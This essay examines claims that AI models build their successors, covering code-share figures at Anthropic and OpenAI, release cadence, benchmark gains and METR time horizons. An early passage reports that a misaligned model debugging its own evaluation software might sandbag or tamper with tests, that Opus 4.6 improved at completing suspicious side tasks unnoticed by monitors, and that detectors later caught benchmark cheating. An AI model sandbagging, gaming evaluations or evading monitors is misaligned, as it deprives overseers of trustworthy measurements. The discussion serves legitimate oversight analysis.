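Anthropic's launch announcement is much vaguer. After "We build Claude with Claude", it says only that Anthropic's engineers write code with Claude Code every day and that every new model is tested on the company's own work first. It then describes what staff noticed about Opus 4.6, for instance that it concentrates on the hardest parts of a task without being told to and handles ambiguous problems with better judgement. These remarks are about how well the model works and don't identify anything that Opus 4.6 did to help make itself.

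The slogan is still probably true of Claude as a family of models, whatever share of the code they wrote. Earlier Claude models must have done most of the work, since Opus 4.6 wasn't usable until its training was well under way. Testing a new model on the company's own work could also help indirectly, because engineers who notice that a snapshot gives up too early can tell the people training it.

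According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used the model "extensively" through Claude Code to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix issues under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its test tasks, collects its answers and records the scores. It can break in ordinary ways. For example, if a test computer runs out of memory, the software may record a failure that wasn't the model's fault.

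Anthropic says a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities. Such a model might make itself look less capable than it is to avoid stricter safeguards. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

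The lack of evidence is less reassuring because Anthropic may have looked for those goals partly with tests that ran on software the model had helped debug. If the model had tampered with the tests, the evidence would have been harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested the model, which provided some independent checks. However, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing, a skill it would need to tamper with the tests.

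A score can also be wrong without tampering. Anthropic warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A model could make a failing test too easy to pass while trying to fix it. Anthropic's testing software did let some errors through. In the month after the release, the company slightly lowered its scores on two tests because an improved detector had found cheating that the original one missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. Nothing suggests that Claude caused these errors.

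OpenAI's team had also used early versions of its model to diagnose evaluations. Mowshowitz wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that he did not believe OpenAI had properly considered the risks of a model helping to create itself, in the system card or anywhere else. In Apollo Research's test of the ability to sabotage work, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, though Apollo also found low rates of covert deception. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes responded to OpenAI's account with "Why are they confessing?!" But outsiders could hardly have learned any of this without the companies' accounts, and Anthropic deserves credit for spelling out the danger.

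### Did Codex build itself?

Ars Technica objected that "built itself" overstates the kind of work that other software firms also give to AI. Landymore made the same objection in the Futurism article *OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using "Itself," Company Claims*, writing that the model "helped the human coders with some of their tasks". Some readers took the news very differently, including one who runs an AI newsletter and posted "so it begins!"

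The objection is valid for the phrase "built itself", but OpenAI used the weaker word "instrumental". Even if the work was ordinary, it may still have been important. Much of building a model is ordinary work, and a crashed training run can delay a release even when the cause is mundane.

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked for a concrete case of a model working as an agent towards a broad goal, such as reducing training time, response time or hardware requirements, rather than as "a mere tool to amplify human effort". Another reader pointed to an agent that, according to its developer, had cut its own running costs by 98% overnight. The first reader was impressed, but replied that this had improved the framework around the model, not the model itself.

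Nothing on OpenAI's February list clearly meets the request. Keeping response times stable during the launch comes closest, but the model did that by adjusting the number of chips to the traffic, not by handling the same traffic with fewer chips.

The best reply came in April, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described a job Codex had done on the company's servers. OpenAI had been splitting the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to share the work among the chip's computing cores, but no fixed number suits every mix of long and short requests. Codex analysed weeks of traffic and wrote its own rules for dividing up the work, which made the model generate tokens over 20% faster.

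By July the models were doing an even wider range of work, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and its other work on kernels cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model, a small, fast model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once instead of producing each token in turn. Answers appear faster when the guesses are better. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then launched and monitored the draft model's training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%.

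This is very close to what the reader wanted. Response speed and hardware requirements were two of the reader's three examples, and OpenAI says the model designed the experiments and intervened in the training on its own. People still contributed a good deal, since they had trained GPT-5.6 to be good at writing kernels and built tools to check that its kernels gave correct results.

Neither announcement reports a shorter training run. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a small training program, but warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Faster token generation might shorten training indirectly, since models write enormous numbers of practice answers during reinforcement learning.

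However, a case from July can't show what was happening in February. Everything on OpenAI's February list that helped to make the model, from debugging the training run to adapting the harness and analysing the trial, is AI-assisted development, in which people set the goals and use AI for part of the work. So are D'Oosterlinck's experiments and the repairs that Opus 4.6 made to its own evaluation software. Scaling the clusters during the launch barely counts even as AI-assisted development, because the model already existed.

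Debugging the training run is the job most likely to lead to accelerating improvement, because it can help finish a model sooner, and that model may be better at debugging the next run. The announcement includes no figures showing whether this happened.

The jobs from April and July are also AI-assisted development, with people doing less of the work. The jobs became broader with each model, and an accelerating loop might well look like this from outside, but OpenAI's percentages measure the cost and speed of running a model, not the speed of developing the next one. The work on the draft model comes closest to full recursive self-improvement, because one AI system ran the experiments on another and supervised its training. But the draft model only predicts the next few tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol to check, and is nothing like a successor to it.

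## How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, and who says so

Anthropic named few of the jobs Claude did on Opus 4.6, but its staff have often given figures for code share, the percentage of an organisation's code that AI writes. In January 2026 one of them put it at "pretty much 100%", while the company's own measurement for May was "more than 80%". The two figures probably count different things, so the lower one doesn't mean that Claude had begun to write less. Neither figure is enough to establish whether Claude is building its own successors.

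### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fortune (2025) called the prediction bold and said such a change could eliminate thousands of software jobs. Amodei was less certain about the twelve-month mark, saying AI "may" by then be writing essentially all code. He still expected programmers to make the overall design decisions.

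The forecast was due by September, when Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* weakened this qualification to "most teams" in its text and left it out of its headline.

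Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a rebuttal that month, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which also gives Amodei's exact words. The post argues that the forecast failed even if read charitably, as being about Anthropic alone. It estimates, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that Claude wrote about 50% of the lines the company merged into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would approach 90% only if one counted all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once.

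The forecast was much further off if it was about everybody's code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, cites a study published in the journal Science in January 2026, ten months after the forecast. The study found that AI had written about 29% of the functions (small units of a program) from the United States in its sample of Python code on GitHub, the website where most programmers store their work. In April 2025, Microsoft gave a figure of about 30% for its own code.

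### The figures around the February releases

In late January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude's share of his code "has been 100% for two+ months now" and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 27 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. In a ten-hour day, 27 would be one every 22 minutes, so he can't have spent long on the average one.

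Cherny is the best source on his own habits, and he repeated the claim at a talk in March, according to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), and on stage in June. He also put the figure for his colleagues at "pretty much 100%", but he is a weaker source on their habits. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Perhaps Cherny was counting throwaway scripts and the spokesperson wasn't. If not, the two company-wide figures conflict, and the spokesperson's is the safer one.

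Ten days later, unnamed insiders in Cowen's column put the share at "effectively 100 percent of the code behind their products". That is closer to Cherny's figure than to the spokesperson's.

Claude Code was also easy to confuse with Claude itself. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) applies its figure to the software "powering new versions of Claude", but the spokesperson's 90% later that month was for Claude Code. TIME magazine reported that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code used in developing future models. The spokesperson had given the same range for the company as a whole, so TIME's figure may be the same estimate with a new description.

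Staff at OpenAI made similar claims about their own work. When asked how much of his coding was done by AI, a researcher there who posts under the name roon replied, "100%, I don't write code anymore". His answer is comparable with Cherny's personal figure, but it isn't evidence of the average across OpenAI.

### The measured figure and the securities filing

The Redwood post had asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more formal than an interview and explain how it was counted. The June essay on recursive self-improvement did most of this. As of May 2026, Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the code it merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

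According to a footnote, the 80% is Claude's share of the lines merged to production, the code that the company runs, while the "90% or more" that Anthropic's leaders had estimated in public also counted scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. The Decoder put the leaders' estimate in its headline and the measured figure further down.

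Anthropic gave a higher number in October, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus says that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), a report for the news site Infobae. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a reason to be careful there that nobody has when posting on X. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that no regulator has judged its accuracy, and the company concedes that outsiders have not checked several of its operating metrics.

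The prospectus also omits the most useful detail in the June footnote. Montoro points out that it doesn't define "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or indicate how much of Claude's code reaches production without human edits. A week later, the headline of Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) had simplified this to 90% of Anthropic's code.

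### Why the figures differ

Most of the disagreement disappears once each figure is next to the code it covers.

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Code it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei | 90% in three to six months (forecast) | Everyone's | Fortune |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Anthropic's | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, "absolutely true" | "Many teams" at Anthropic, and some other companies | Redwood Research |
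| October 2025 | Redwood's author | About 50% | Lines merged at Anthropic | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "100%" | His own | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | The rest of Anthropic's | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Anthropic's | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | About 90% | Claude Code's | Nolan |
| January 2026 | roon, of OpenAI | "100%" | His own | Nolan |
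| February 2026 | Unnamed insiders | "effectively 100 percent" | The code behind Anthropic's products | Cowen |
| March 2026 | TIME magazine | 70% to 90% | Code used in developing future models | TIME magazine |
| June 2026 | Cherny | "100% written by Claude Code" | Claude Code's | Fortune (2026) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production, as of May | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | "90% or more" | Anthropic's, with scripts and experiments | Anthropic |
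| October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | Over 90% | Code contributions in September | Montoro |

Claude could be writing 100% of one engineer's code, 90% of the code for the product that engineer works on, and 80% of the company's code at the same time. The people who build Claude Code probably use it more than anyone else, since they are also testing it.

The percentage depends just as much on which code is counted. Suppose a team using Claude produces 20,000 lines of code in a week. Claude writes 15,000 of them as scripts and experiments that someone runs once and throws away. The team merges the other 5,000 into the shared codebase, 4,000 of them written by Claude and 1,000 by people. Claude has then written 95% of all the code (19,000 lines), but 80% of the merged code.

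The merged lines were made in 50 separate changes. Claude worked out the approach and wrote the code for 20 of them, or 40%. In the other 30, a person decided how the change should work and Claude wrote some or all of the code. The team could truthfully publish 95%, 80% or 40%. If it counted every change in which Claude had written at least one line, it might get nearly 100%.

The estimate from Anthropic's leaders is like the 95% in this example, and the company's measured figure is like the 80%. No figure in the table is like the 40%, because none measures what Claude designed.

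It can also be unclear whether a figure covers new code or all of a company's code. Suppose people have written a million lines over several years, and the company then adds 250,000 lines in three months, 80% of them by Claude. Claude has then written 200,000 of 1.25 million lines, or 16% of the total. Anthropic's June figure is for new code. Cowen's "code behind their products" sounds like all the code. If so, "effectively 100 percent" is very unlikely to have been true in February 2026, because Claude's share of new code had been in the low single digits a year earlier, and Anthropic would have had to replace nearly everything its engineers had written since 2021.

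### Output per engineer

The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure whether anyone is producing more. Claude's share would be 90% if it took over nine tenths of the writing and the total stayed the same. It would also be 90% if people wrote as much code as before and Claude added nine times that amount, making the total ten times larger. Anthropic has therefore also published figures for the volume of code.

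At the top of the June essay, Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Further down, it gives a clearer comparison, saying that the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The two figures can't both be exact, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so the five-year average must be higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 was double that of earlier years, for example, the average was 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

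The prospectus also uses 2024 as its baseline. Montoro reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September 2026 as in 2024. Combined with the June figure, this would mean output rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

Some of that rise is probably real. Stronger models came out over the summer, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But "contributed" in October may cover more than "merged" did in June. An average can also be far higher than the typical engineer's figure. If nine engineers out of ten produce 8 times as much as in 2024 and the tenth, who runs a large team of agents, produces 378 times as much, the average is 45 times, but the typical engineer still produces 8 times as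 much. The June essay uses both "on average" and "typical", so it's unclear whether its figure of 8 was the average or the typical engineer's.

The volume figures also provide a rough check on the code shares. If output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the other 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers who, according to the prospectus, increasingly "direct and review" surely don't type four times as much as they did then. If they typed the same amount as in 2024, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90%, or other software produces most of the remainder, or the two figures count different things.

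None of this shows that the code is worth 45 times as much. Anthropic wrote in June that even its eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The same essay notes that programmers on GitHub saved about a billion changes in 2025 and were on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Hardly anyone would claim that the world's software was improving 14 times as fast. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, had trouble finding any connection between his company's AI usage and useful new features. "That link is not there yet," he said, in a remark quoted in Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?*

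Estimates of the productivity gain vary widely and are much lower than the gain in code volume. Amodei said in October 2025 that teams at Anthropic were roughly ten times as productive. Redwood's author guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

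Simple arithmetic supports the lower estimates. If writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's week and Claude makes it instant, the same work takes 60% of a week, which makes the engineer about 1.7 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, the engineer would need Claude to take over nine tenths of all their work, including planning, reviewing and meetings. But *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and that 80% of the delays in Claude's sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

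The arithmetic leaves out work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one kind of API error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have given someone four years for this, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work. But customers got a more reliable service, and the number of lines in those fixes is a poor measure of that benefit.

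### From code share to "Claude builds Claude"

Anthropic's slogan in February was "We build Claude with Claude", in which people do the building. Many readers took the code shares to support something stronger, that Claude builds Claude. The argument needs four premises:

1. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.
2. This includes most of the code that Anthropic uses to make new models.
3. Writing that code is most of the work of making a model.
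4. Whoever writes the code also makes the decisions that matter.

Claude was clearly writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, and probably by January. The case is weaker for the period when Opus 4.6 was developed. Much of that work took place in 2025, and by Redwood's estimate Claude was writing about half of the merged lines in October of that year.

A company-wide figure is also poor evidence of Claude's share of the code used to make new models, because it includes code for apps, billing systems and websites. If that other code made up 70% of new code, and Claude wrote 95% of it but only 60% of the training code, the company-wide figure would still be nearly 85%. Only TIME's figure of 70% to 90% is specifically about the code used to make new models, and it's a wide range with no published method.

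Writing code is a large part of making a model, but the June essay counts research separately from engineering. Research includes deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The prospectus says Claude also takes part in experiments, produces and processes training data, and helps test models for safety. Anthropic credits this work with improving its compute multipliers, the factors by which better methods cut the computing power needed for a model of the same quality. Claude's role is therefore larger than its share of the code would suggest, so Anthropic's separate estimate of how much research Claude leads is more relevant here.

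The premise about decisions is the weakest of the four. For decades, compilers have produced almost all of the instructions that computers run, and many compilers translate their own source code. Nobody concludes that compilers build themselves, because people decide what the programs should do. If an engineer describes each function in detail and Claude types it, Claude's share of the code is 100%, but its role is fairly similar to a compiler's.

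Claude often does more than a compiler, which doesn't determine how a program works. An engineer can ask Claude to find out why a network slows down under heavy load and leave the method to Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. This was 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, which puts the November 2025 rate at about 26%. People therefore still had to step in on most of these tasks when Anthropic was building Opus 4.6.

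People still choose the goals, but they can't be checking every line carefully, so human review is a weaker reason to call them the code's authors now than it was in February. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would be merging 4,500 at the rate in the prospectus, and reading them at 500 lines an hour would take nine hours. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before it can merge.

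Anthropic answers the objection that humans still do the most important work, which is choosing the problems to work on. It argues that most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at, and seldom from sudden great ideas. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each person can direct far more work than before. Models may also acquire good judgement in time, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

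Anthropic presents this as an argument that Claude speeds up its research, and it is a good one. It is a much weaker argument that Claude itself does the building, because people still direct the work, even if each person directs more of it than before. The suggestion that Claude may acquire judgement is about the future, and Anthropic calls its evidence for it early and narrow.

The company has also begun to use one of its own phrases more loosely. The timeline in the June essay ends with "Closing the loop", a stage dated "20XX?" in which agents build and train models themselves. In the October prospectus, as Montoro describes it, closing the loop is the process, already under way, in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the phrase to mean recursive self-improvement, and reads the filing as a plan to achieve it before rivals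 do. An investor could wrongly conclude from the prospectus that Anthropic had already reached the last stage of the June timeline.

Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026, separating decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it. The same analysis of the teams that train Claude would show more about who builds it than any of the percentages in the table.

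## Whether faster releases meant faster progress

Cowen considered the day historic partly because of who wrote the code and partly because of how quickly new models were being released. Anthropic and OpenAI had each replaced a strong model within about ten weeks, and Cowen expected later replacements to come faster still. But a company can release models more often without improving them any faster if each release is a smaller improvement.

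### Cowen's arithmetic

In the extract on Marginal Revolution, Cowen estimates how much the pace of improvement might rise. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December 2025 and a much more powerful successor less than two months later. Gaps of six months or even a year had been common. At the new rate, Cowen writes, there could easily be four major updates in a year. Each model would help with the next, so after the third update the next might take only a month, and the rest of the year could bring six more. He concludes that the pace of improvement "might be as much as five to ten times higher", depending on the exact numbers.

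Four updates a year is a cautious estimate. OpenAI released the two Codex models 49 days apart, a pace that would give seven releases a year if it continued. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by 73 days, which would give five.

The "five to ten times" figure is much less cautious. It probably comes from comparing monthly releases with one every six months, which would be a sixfold increase, or one a year, which would be twelvefold. Monthly releases would be only 1.6 times as frequent as releases 49 days apart, the gap that prompted the argument.

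Long gaps between releases were also no longer normal by February. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2-Codex only 29 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out on 19 November. OpenAI then took 49 days to release GPT-5.3-Codex, so its gap had grown. By the release dates that Epoch AI lists, Anthropic took 73 days to follow Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. That was shorter than the 111 days between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but only two days shorter than the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

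If nothing stopped the gaps between releases from shrinking as they do in Mowshowitz's endless series, infinitely many models would arrive within 300 days. The series starts with a gap of 60 days and each gap is 80% of the one before, so the gaps run 60, 48, 38, 31, 25 and so on.

Now suppose that training, testing and approving a model takes at least 30 days, however much AI helps. The first four gaps are the same as before and total 177 days. After that every gap is 30 days, so six more models arrive in the first year, for a total of ten. Every later year brings about twelve. This is closer to Cowen's own scenario, which allows for such delays and levels off at one update a month.

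Even a steady twelve models a year could bring very fast progress if each were a big improvement. Cowen's conclusion holds only if each monthly model improves on the last by about as much as models that used to take six months or a year. He gives no argument for this. If a company improves its models at a constant rate but releases them six times as often, each release brings a sixth of the improvement.

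### How large the February steps were

The companies' launch figures show anything from a tiny loss to a near doubling.

| New model and its predecessor | Test | What it tests | Predecessor | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering in four programming languages | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| | SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% |
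| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Using a computer through typed commands | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| | OSWorld-Verified | Office tasks on a visual desktop | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in Python software | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| | ARC-AGI-2 | Working out the rule behind unfamiliar visual puzzles | 37.6% | 68.8% |

The flat score on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of how capable Opus 4.6 was, because models had little room left to improve on the test. Epoch ran the test independently and got 79% for Opus 4.6 and 77% for Opus 4.5. By mid-November 2026, the best score by any model was only 83%.

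GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which left plenty of room for improvement, so that explanation doesn't work for this model. But OpenAI says it used fewer tokens than any earlier model to get its score. Doing the same work for less money is a real improvement, and the percentage of problems solved doesn't measure it.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved impressively on OSWorld-Verified, closing more than three quarters of the remaining gap to the human score of about 72%. But it only matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a test of office work from 44 occupations. Opus 4.6's gains were just as uneven. It scored 27% in Epoch's results for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, up from its predecessor's 5%, but OpenAI's December model had already reached 46%. Opus 4.6 gained one point on a test of factual knowledge.

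Epoch's index combines many such tests into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch, the best score has risen fairly steadily, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The February models can be compared with that trend to see whether they were above it.

In the scores Epoch used in September, Opus 4.5 had 150.0 and Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, had 155.0. (Epoch's later scores for them were 152 and 156, because it re-estimates the whole scale as results come in.) That five-point gain is large, since the gain at the trend rate would have been 2.8 points. GPT-5.3-Codex had 156.2, only about one point more than GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model until then, which was released 56 days earlier. At the trend rate, the gain would have been two points.

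The trend line was at 157.1 on 5 February, slightly above both new models. Opus 4.6 was therefore a big improvement for Anthropic, but much of it was catching up, and the best model in the world was about as good as a straight-line trend predicted. This counts against a large jump, but can't rule out a small one because the scores are uncertain by two or three points.

### METR's time horizons

The best evidence for a large jump comes from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times the ones who succeed. For tasks that nobody has completed, it estimates how long an expert would need. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve showing how the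 model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

The curve has a simple formula. If a task takes a person *t* hours, a model with a time horizon of *h* hours succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β is how steeply success falls. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 imply an *h* of 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6. The formula then gives a success rate of about 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

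The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and the tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half.

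METR added both February models to its chart on 20 February. Opus 4.6 was far above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.3-Codex was about level with GPT-5.2, at roughly 6.5 hours according to Aigazine. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to a quarter. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. The 6.5-hour figure for GPT-5.3-Codex predates the correction, so the right figure is probably somewhat lower.

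The time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and METR's first interval for it ran from under two hours to over 20. Taken at face value, the increase from five hours to 12 in 73 days means doubling about every two months. Cotra puts the average doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at a little over six months, and more recent estimates put it at four months.

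Whether Opus 4.6 beat that trend depends on statistical choices. In a note of 20 March, METR (2026) tried several that were all reasonable or at least instructive.

| How METR calculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
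| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour result is strange because giving the model credit for more successes shortens its horizon. This happens because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed trivial tasks. The standard curve can only fit those failures by falling very gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall steeply and reach 50% at a shorter length. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve at the far end.

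The adjustment for task lengths corrects for errors in METR's estimates of those lengths. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, so a model that solves those tasks looks better than it should. METR is very uncertain about how large the correction should be.

Excluding METR's public tasks makes the biggest difference to the argument. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was almost entirely due to a few tasks from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. With the lower figure for Opus 4.6, Opus's horizon would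 have doubled in about four and a half months, and there would be no apparent acceleration.

Models could have seen the public tasks during training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. These tasks are also closer to AI research than most of the others, which is a good reason to keep them in when studying recursive self-improvement. But a claim that progress has changed speed shouldn't depend on five tasks out of 228.

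Some of the evidence for a real improvement doesn't depend on the curve. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that METR expects to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. On 14 January Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. By 5 March she thought that was much too low and guessed it would be over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

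Progress became harder to measure. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to time, and Cotra suspects that they also differ in structure from short ones. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can often be split into smaller jobs. Similarly, a hundred-question arithmetic test may take an hour, but it consists of a hundred half-minute tasks. If large software projects are like that, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might keep working on a project of almost any size.

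A steady doubling time could also hide an acceleration, because some doublings require more improvement than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the doublings of 2025 and 2026 required more improvement than some of the earlier ones did.

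### The releases after February

Epoch's list gives the dates of most of the companies' releases up to the end of July. Both companies released models again on 22 September.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5th) |
| March | | GPT-5.4 (5th), GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano (17th) |
| April | Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 (23rd) |
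| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | GPT-5.5 Instant (5th) |
| June | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9th) |
| September | Opus 5.5 (22nd) | New release (22nd) |

Cowen's prediction of four major updates in a year came true months early. Anthropic had updated Opus four times by 22 September. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by 9 July, and followed them with a fourth release in September.

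Updates had not sped up to one a month by September. After Opus 4.6, the gaps between Opus models were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. The gaps between OpenAI's main models grew, from 28 days to 49 and then 77. One-month gaps also weren't new, since GPT-5.2 had come 28 days after GPT-5.1 in 2025. In Mowshowitz's shrinking series, each gap is shorter than the last by a steady fraction, and neither company's gaps follow that pattern.

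Counting every model gives a higher rate of release. Anthropic launched seven between 5 February and 24 July, or one every 28 days on average, the rate Cowen had imagined for the end of the year. But many of the models in such a count are smaller and cheaper. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 143.6 on Epoch's index, lower than the 147.1 of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. A release like that may be very useful to customers who want quick answers, but it doesn't advance the frontier.

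The two companies launched models more often after 5 February, but the best score in Epoch's index rose at about the same rate. They launched models in the index on nine occasions from 5 August 2025 to 4 February 2026, and on 13 in the following six months. The best score rose by 7.6 points in the first period and 7.4 in the second. The launch counts are rough because Epoch leaves out some models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Mythos Preview.

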